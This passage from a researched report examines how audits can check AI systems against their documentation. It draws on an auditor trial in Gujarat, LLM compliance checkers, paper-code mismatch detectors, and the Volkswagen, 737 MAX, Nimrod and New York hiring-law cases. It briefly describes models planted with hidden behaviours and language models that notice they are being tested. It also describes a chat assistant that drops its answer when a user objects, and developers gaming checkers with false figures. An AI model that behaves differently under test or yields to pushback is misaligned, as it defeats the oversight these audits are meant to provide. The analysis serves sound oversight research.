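|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Fee | About $480, from the plant | $900, from a central fund |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, fees range from $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely the auditor's readings match the engineers' |

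Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. Most of their readings were just below the limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% of the plants were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better firms joining the trial can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, though. In the trial group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

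About six months after the last audit, plants in the trial group also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

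The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but this comparison was not randomised. Some of the changes would probably not work on their own. A higher fee, for instance, does not stop a plant from looking for a lenient auditor.

### What carries over to AI audits

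The trial strongly supports the theory that auditors are more lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. It also shows that a regulator can correct much of this leniency without finding new auditors.

A regulator could use the same arrangement for the X-ray tool by assigning the auditor, paying the auditor from a common fund and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test should be easier for software than for a factory, because the second team can run the same version of the tool on the same scans. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ.

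It would help less with claims that an auditor can check only against the developer's own records, such as who labelled the training scans. In Gujarat the regulator set the limits, whereas an AI developer sets many of its own, so even an honest auditor may have little to test.

The arrangement also needs enough auditors and a regulator that acts on their reports. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, while Malta's register listed one auditor in 2026. The Gujarat regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, so plants had good reason to fear an accurate report. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The auditors in the trial knew how to take a reading and often chose not to, whereas an honest auditor of an AI system may not know which test to run.

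### Models that read technical documentation

Assessors may have more documentation than they can read closely, so researchers have tested whether language models could help. Almost no real technical documentation written for the EU AI Act is public, so *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used fictional documentation generated by GPT-4.1 mini.

The model first described fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, including exam proctoring and credit scoring. It then planned whether and how each system would break one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of the documentation that a provider might give an assessor. This produced 120 excerpts, which legal experts mostly considered plausible.

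Six people with legal training, ranging from students to qualified lawyers, judged the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the likelihood of compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One excerpt about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

Ten language models then rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median rating, with an agreement of 0.863, and was within one point of it on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, reached 0.624. It rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did and only 2% as less compliant.

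Gemini's agreement figure of 0.863 doesn't show that it is a better judge than the lawyers. The lawyers' figure uses a different formula, and the median of three ratings is easier to agree with than one person's rating because it is steadier.

Leniency also matters more than the average suggests. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that the worse mistake is to pass a system that breaks the law, because nobody will then repair it. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its ratings became less lenient but agreed less well with the experts on the other measures.

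The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the test is easier than real work in one respect, because GPT-4.1 mini had instructions to write each violation into the text. A real provider that forgot to test its system on elderly patients might not mention them at all.

### PASTA and the public compliance checkers

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool for small teams without lawyers. The developer fills in a model card with 23 sections, which took users about 28 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4 then compares the sections with the articles of five laws, including the EU AI Act. It skips unrelated pairs and scores each remaining pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (a critical violation).

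A run takes less than two minutes and costs about $3. For comparison, three lawyers each rated 324 pairs of sections and articles. They took almost nine hours on average and, at $50 an hour, cost about $435 each.

PASTA's violation scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the lawyers' median scores and were within one point of them 94% of the time. The 94% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because severe violations were uncommon in the sample and a tool that gave a score of 0 every time might also have come close. PASTA tended to understate the severe violations, which regulators most need to catch.

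Yang and colleagues' choice of pairs is also a problem. They ran PASTA first and gave the lawyers the sections where it had reported the worst violations, so the lawyers had little chance to find violations that PASTA had missed in the other sections.

Many developers use simpler tools. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 publicly available checkers, chosen from 45 they inspected in September 2025. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight are questionnaires, two are chat assistants and two analyse technical material.

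The researchers saw no sign that any of the 12 checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Ten covered the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, documentation and accuracy. A developer could learn that its triage software is high-risk but not that it needs to report accuracy separately for women and men.

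Tao and colleagues also filled in the eight questionnaires for each of six invented systems, which produced 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is right, because the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports often didn't specify which facts were missing.

The chat assistants had a different problem, inconsistency. One classified the same system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another test, an assistant changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but an assistant that changes its answer so easily might also accept a bad objection.

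The study gives no error rate for the checkers because the researchers did not try to determine the correct legal answer for every output. It is better evidence of what the tools leave out than of how often they are wrong.

### Why a false document can score well

AIReg-Bench and PASTA both judge what a developer has written about a system, and most of the public checkers similarly judge a user's answers. Suppose the X-ray company knows that its tool flags only 84% of urgent scans from patients over 80. If the company reports this figure, a model reading the document may mark it as a weakness. If the company writes 92% instead, the model cannot detect that the figure is false and will probably give the document a better score.

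A company could also rerun the checker, changing the wording each time, until the score is good enough. At $3 a run, this would be much cheaper than retraining the tool. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a favourable assessment, and Tao and colleagues make a similar point about users who leave out facts or describe things ambiguously.

None of these experiments measured how often such tricks work. AIReg-Bench could not have done so, because its excerpts describe fictional systems. They can describe a violation, but no statement in them can be false without a real system to check it against.

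COMPL-AI, one of the public checkers, partly avoids the problem by using a model's results on benchmark tests. Marino and Lane argue that an automated inspector needs information that is complete, current and verifiable. They call verifying information from untrusted suppliers an open problem.

Reading tools can still save an assessor time, for instance by finding a missing section or two contradictory statements. A good score is a reason to start testing the system, and a regulator should not accept it as a substitute.

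### Finding mismatches between descriptions and code

Experiments that compare research papers with their code come closest to checking a design document against its software. Computer scientists often publish a paper describing a method along with code that implements it, and the two don't always match.

In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from complaints on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and from reports by people who had tried to reproduce published results. In one case, the paper's formula scales and shifts numbers inside a neural network, but the code first squeezes the scale and the shift into the range 0 to 1. The researchers also had GPT-5 plant 543 mismatches in the code for other papers.

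They then gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked them to list the mismatches. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. GPT-5 found 70% of the planted ones, but may have had an advantage because it had written them.

The models were best at detecting that the code lacked a step described in the paper, and worst at detecting important code that the paper didn't describe. Auditors may need the most help with this second kind of mismatch, which includes undisclosed functions in an AI system.

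*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that does considerably better. It divides the work among several agents, each a copy of a language model with its own task. Some agents check whether a paper's claims appear in its code, and others check whether important steps in the code appear in the paper. An auditor with a traceability register can also search in both directions.

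Searching both ways produced many false alarms at first. A sentence in a paper often fits several valid programs, and an agent would assume one of them and report the others as mismatches. Agents also reported trivial code that no paper would mention. The researchers added a discussion stage, in which agents return to the paper to settle what a sentence means, and a filter for trivial details. The table shows the results on the 92 real mismatches with GPT-5.4, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

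| Method | Mismatches found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 54 (58.7%) | 5 |
| Several agents searching both ways | 69 (75.0%) | 24 |
| Several agents with discussion and filtering | 74 (80.4%) | 5 |

About 94% of the full system's counted reports were correct, compared with 92% for one model working alone. Liu and colleagues counted wrong or trivial reports as false alarms and left out reports of genuine mismatches outside the set of 92 mismatches. They also tried the system on 20 recent conference papers, where it reported 45 genuine mismatches and 3 false ones, compared with 29 and 3 for one model alone. Nobody knows how many mismatches those papers contain, so this test can't show how many the system missed.

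The researchers could not test every method on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 because of the cost, and stronger models have appeared since. The best systems today can probably find more than 80% of mismatches. The 18 mismatches that the full system missed still matter more than its five false alarms because, as Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out, a person can dismiss a false alarm, but a missed mismatch gives false assurance.

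These detection rates may overstate how well models would do on confidential documents. Somebody had already noticed the 92 mismatches, and the rest may be harder to find. The researchers pooled all the mismatches they could confirm in 20 papers, and GPT-5 had found 51% of the 129. The models may also have seen some of the papers during training, whereas an auditor's model would have no memory of an unpublished design document. Without the paper, the tested models still found about half as many of the real mismatches as they did with it, partly because the code often came with a summary of the method.

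A good design document should be easier to check than a research paper, because many of the false alarms came from vague sentences, and an exact threshold leaves less room for interpretation. The problem extends beyond AI research. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar set of tests for software used in biology.

Neither SciCoQA nor Dude measured how many mismatches a human auditor would find, so it is unclear whether 80% is better or worse than current practice. Their models also read the code without running it. They could detect that the X-ray tool accepts unlisted scanners, but not that it misses 16% of urgent scans from patients over 80, because that fault is in the weights.

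### A full audit with planted faults

None of these experiments tested a full audit of an AI system with known faults planted in it. The Gujarat trial came closest, since it used real auditors and compared their reports with independent measurements, but the auditors were inspecting factories. SciCoQA planted faults in code that nobody ran. AuditBench planted hidden behaviours in language models, but its investigator had no design document to compare them with. The trial that added model cards to Hugging Face counted downloads and did not look for faults.

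Researchers could combine these designs. They could make many copies of the X-ray tool and plant one fault in some of them, such as accepting unlisted scanners, performing badly on elderly patients or sending scans to an undisclosed server. They would then randomly give some auditors a precise design document and others a vague one, and count the planted faults each group found. The other copies should have no planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who reports faults everywhere would get a perfect score.

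Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose auditors with the precise document find 80% of the faults and the others find 50%. The trial would need about 39 faulty copies in each group, each audited separately, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Brundage and colleagues put the low end of the cost of a basic audit of a leading AI company at $300,000, so 78 such audits would cost more than $23 million. Audits of a small medical tool should cost far less, and planting several faults in each copy would reduce the number of audits needed.

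## Case records in which the document and the practice parted

Until someone runs such a trial, official investigations offer the most detailed evidence of how systems differ from the documents that describe them. Three good records concern cars and aircraft, and a fourth concerns AI hiring tools. The main kind of failure is different in each.

| Kind of failure | What happens | How it might look for the X-ray tool | Case |
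|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The developer leaves something out of the document | The tool sends scans to a server that the document doesn't mention | Volkswagen's diesel cars |
| Drift | The system changes and the document doesn't | The company retrains the model and keeps the old accuracy figure | Boeing's 737 MAX |
| Empty form | The developer fills in the document without doing the analysis | The company copies its list of risks from another product | The Royal Air Force's Nimrod |
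| Non-application | The company decides that the rule doesn't cover it, or ignores the rule | The company calls the tool a scheduling aid and writes no document | New York City's law on hiring tools |

The kinds overlap (Boeing's case includes both drift and omission), but they need different remedies. A regulator who rereads the document after every update may catch drift but won't learn about a function the developer never mentioned.

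### Volkswagen's missing entry

Most cars contain software that adjusts the emission controls to the driving conditions, for instance when the engine needs more power to climb a steep hill. Such software is often legal, as Scientific American explained during the scandal. American regulators call each of these functions an auxiliary emission control device. According to the clean transport research organisation ICCT (2016), a manufacturer applying for a certificate must list every such device, justify it and name the parameters it senses, which makes the list similar to a small design document.

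Volkswagen did not disclose, in its applications for US emissions certification, software that recognised an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, this software turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The engineers who prepared a second set of engine settings for the test almost certainly knew its purpose. The agency's staff had much less chance of discovering it, because they couldn't tell from the list that an entry was missing, and the cars did meet the standard in the laboratory.

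DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University, working with ICCT, found raised emissions in 2014 when they measured the cars in use. The EPA and California's regulator then demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software. It later said that 11 million of its diesel vehicles worldwide had it.

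The researchers had found the fault by testing the cars in conditions the manufacturer had not prepared for, without reading any code. But they could not establish the cause, which required regulators with the power to withhold a certificate.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later built a program to search firmware, the software stored in a car's engine-control computer, for functions that recognise an emissions test. The program finished analysing 924 of 963 firmware versions. Of these, 406 contained a defeat device, the legal name for a function that weakens emission controls outside the test, and 333 had at least one active profile for recognising a test. One version, released for the Passat in December 2014, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn during a laboratory test on rollers. Volkswagen was therefore still refining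 the defeat device at the end of 2014, the same year that outsiders had measured the cars' emissions.

The other 73 versions contained the function but had no active profile. UC San Diego, where some of the researchers worked, explained that car manufacturers enabled the code by entering particular parameters. An auditor who read only the code therefore could not have told which cars were cheating. An auditor who reads only a learned model's code has the same problem, because the model's behavior also depends on its weights.

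The analysis shows that an auditor could have compared the list with the firmware and found a function that didn't belong there, but not that this would have been easy in 2009. Contag and colleagues already knew that Volkswagen had cheated and roughly how, and searching code for a known trick is easier than searching it for anything undisclosed.

The American disclosure rule already covered the software that Volkswagen had left out of its disclosure, so regulators changed the testing first. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that in September 2015 the agency told manufacturers it would add checks designed to look for defeat devices. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, likewise said that dynamometer testing, which runs cars on rollers, "is just not enough anymore."

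The European rules banned defeat devices with effectively the same exceptions as the American rules. ICCT found that the two differed in how a manufacturer obtained an exception and in the penalties for hiding a device. Such penalties matter because a duty to list every function has little force if omissions go unpunished. But where the duty exists, a manufacturer that hides a function at least can't claim later that the regulator approved it.

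The case is a good argument for running some tests of AI systems that the developer can't recognise as tests. Such tests are becoming harder to arrange because language models sometimes output remarks that they are being tested, even though no one programmed them to check.

### The 737 MAX and a design that moved on

The position of the engines on Boeing's 737 MAX tended to make the aircraft's nose rise, which can lead to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, depended on Boeing's account of what this software did and how dangerous a malfunction would be.

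According to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, congressional investigators found that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical and described it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. The investigators concluded that Boeing had wanted to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

The software then changed. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing did not share critical changes to MCAS with the FAA and was slow to hand over a formal risk assessment. The delivered software relied on a single sensor, and its operation violated Boeing's own design guidelines. The FAA had therefore judged the risk partly from descriptions that no longer matched the aircraft.

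A change like this can make an entire, unedited risk analysis wrong. Suppose the company behind the X-ray tool first lets it move a scan by at most five places in the queue. The company reasons that a mistake will delay a patient by about twenty minutes, and rates the risk as low. Later the company removes the limit to make the tool more useful. A mistake can now leave an urgent scan at the end of the queue overnight, but the document still gives the twenty-minute delay and the low rating. An auditor who checks only whether the analysis is internally consistent will find no fault, because the analysis was sound for the earlier tool.

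Some Boeing employees raised concerns about MCAS and its dependence on one sensor, but the company dismissed those concerns. The FAA could have asked for a new assessment if it had known about the changes. Pilots were in the worst position, because Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. It also failed to disclose that an alert was not working on most of the fleet. The alert was supposed to warn the crew when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, a sign that one of them was faulty.

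The mismatch became public after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the plane's nose down when it shouldn't have. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

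The committee's Democratic majority wrote that report, and its Republicans did not endorse it. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes Sam Graves, their senior member, as saying the investigation "began by concluding that our system was broken and worked backwards from there". His objection gives some reason to doubt the report's verdict on the certification system as a whole, but less reason to doubt its finding on undisclosed changes, which rests on Boeing's internal communications.

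The FAA required changes to the design before the aircraft could carry passengers again, and the House committee began drafting legislation to improve oversight of certification. Requiring design changes is a stronger response than letting the developer correct the document.

A regulator could catch some drift by making each risk assessment expire when the system changes, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings. This would have made it harder for engineers to change the software while everyone assumed that somebody else had updated the assessment, though it would not have stopped a company determined to describe a new system as an old one.

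### Nimrod and the assumption of safety

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Operators of petrochemical plants and some other facilities must submit one to a regulator (Sujan et al., 2016). The UK Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for 30 years.

The defence company BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod team drew up the document, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

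On 2 September 2006, Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) gave the physical cause as leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe.

The government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had "missed the key dangers". The people who prepared it had assumed from the aircraft's long record that it was "safe anyway", so they treated the work as filling in forms. In extracts published in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave writes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the crash.

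Thirty years of flying is evidence that a fatal fire is unlikely on an average flight, but it can't show that fuel will never reach a hot pipe, particularly as the aircraft gets older. The developer of the X-ray tool might similarly point out that hospitals have used it on two million scans without a complaint. That would be even weaker evidence, because a patient whose scan waited too long may never learn that the tool was responsible.

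All three organisations were in a position to notice. The ministry had paid for the document and, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, simply accepted that BAE Systems had completed it. The independent adviser did not prevent the failure either. The manufacturer knew the aircraft, the ministry had its own specialists and the adviser was there to check them, but each could assume that another had done the difficult part.

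Comparing the safety case with the aircraft sentence by sentence might not have helped either, because the safety case had missed the most important dangers. An inspector who started from the aircraft and asked where leaking fuel could meet a hot surface would have had a better chance of finding the design flaws, which had been there for decades.

The crash of XV230 is evidence against documents written without thought. It is less clearly evidence against requiring documents, since Haddon-Cave believed that the same document, done properly, would have saved the crew. Nobody can test that belief, but it is plausible because someone could have found the danger by looking at the pipes.

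Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that Haddon-Cave's review also criticised military safety cases in general, finding that they had encouraged "paper safety" at the expense of real safety and did not give value for money. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. This is probably true. A regulator can't mandate a good attitude, but it can require the people who write the risk analysis to inspect the system first and record what they found.

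It is still uncertain whether safety cases work in general. Sujan et al. describe them as an accepted method in several industries, but also cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective for regulatory oversight. That should worry AI regulators who are borrowing the idea. An AI developer's risk analysis can also become a formality, especially if the developer starts writing it after deciding to release the model.

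### New York's missing bias audits

The fourth case concerns companies that published no document. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools, which score or select people for jobs and promotions. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. DCWP has enforced the law since July 2023.

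The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law.

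For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

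Only 11 employers had posted both. Nobody outside the companies knows how many had to comply, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could therefore use the same tool in slightly different ways, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool.

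Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The employer may have no such tool, have never heard of the law, think it is exempt, or have hidden the report on an obscure page. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

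Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors gave a different picture in interviews for Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024). According to Wright and colleagues' summary of the interviews, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began their search.

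The law gives employers a financial reason not to publish an audit that found a problem. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap is wide enough to suggest that the law misses a good deal of this software, though it doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because not all such software is an automated decision tool under the law.

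Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can hide a low ratio. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 500 men and 500 women, and its tool selects 250 of the men and 210 of the women. The ratio for women is 0.84, which looks acceptable. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If 100 of these were men, of whom the tool selected 50, and 100 were women, of whom it selected 10, the true ratio would be

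(220 ÷ 600) ÷ (300 ÷ 600) = 0.73.

Gerchick and colleagues found that the tools could often be in violation of the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data.

Job applicants would struggle to notice any of this. The students had training and knew what to look for, but they often failed to find an audit or a notice after clicking through 17 or more pages on average. An applicant who finds nothing can't tell whether a tool was involved.

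### The Comptroller's check on the checkers

DCWP could have noticed this, but it mostly waited for complaints. In a December 2025 assessment, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

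The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but had used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

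The department had not fully investigated these "potential" violations, but the difference between one and 17 is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgments. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more cooperative employers. Neither review could reveal much about companies that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints and rarely receives them would lack such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better training and more technical help. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint,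 the steps that would have addressed non-application most directly.

That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

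Other states have copied only parts of the law. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut will require notices about hiring tools from October 2027 but no bias audits, although a court may consider evidence that a company tested for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, and required notice. The Illinois approach avoids one weakness of New York's, because an employer can't comply by publishing a bad result, but someone still has to discover that result.

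A city could reduce null compliance by making every large employer declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it claims to be exempt, explain why. The EU AI Act requires a similar explanation from providers that decide a system with a listed use is not high-risk. New York could also keep a public register of audits, which DCWP apparently lacks. Gerchick and colleagues found companies replacing the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address.

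### Faults caught before harm

The three car and aircraft cases, like the examples in Power's book, are on record because something went wrong, so they can't show how often documents fail. If an engineer at another manufacturer compared a safety assessment with the delivered software, found an outdated limit and had it corrected, there would have been no crash and probably no public report.

Patel's example of the missing cipher suites is closer to a success, because the evaluator found the mismatch before the product received its certificate. The success is modest because a missing encryption option may not have harmed anyone.

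If the accounts of New York's unpublished audits are right, the auditors measured the tools, found low ratios and told their clients. The audits therefore did what they were supposed to do, up to the point where the employer had to act. Some clients may have repaired or dropped the tool after reading the report, while others may have kept using it unchanged.

Regulators are well placed to keep records that could replace some of this guesswork. A notified body could publish each year how many systems it compared with their documents, how many serious mismatches it found before release, and whether the provider then changed the system or only the document. Three disasters among 1,000 approved systems would look bad, but readers could judge the checks more fairly if they knew whether those checks had led to 60 repairs or none.
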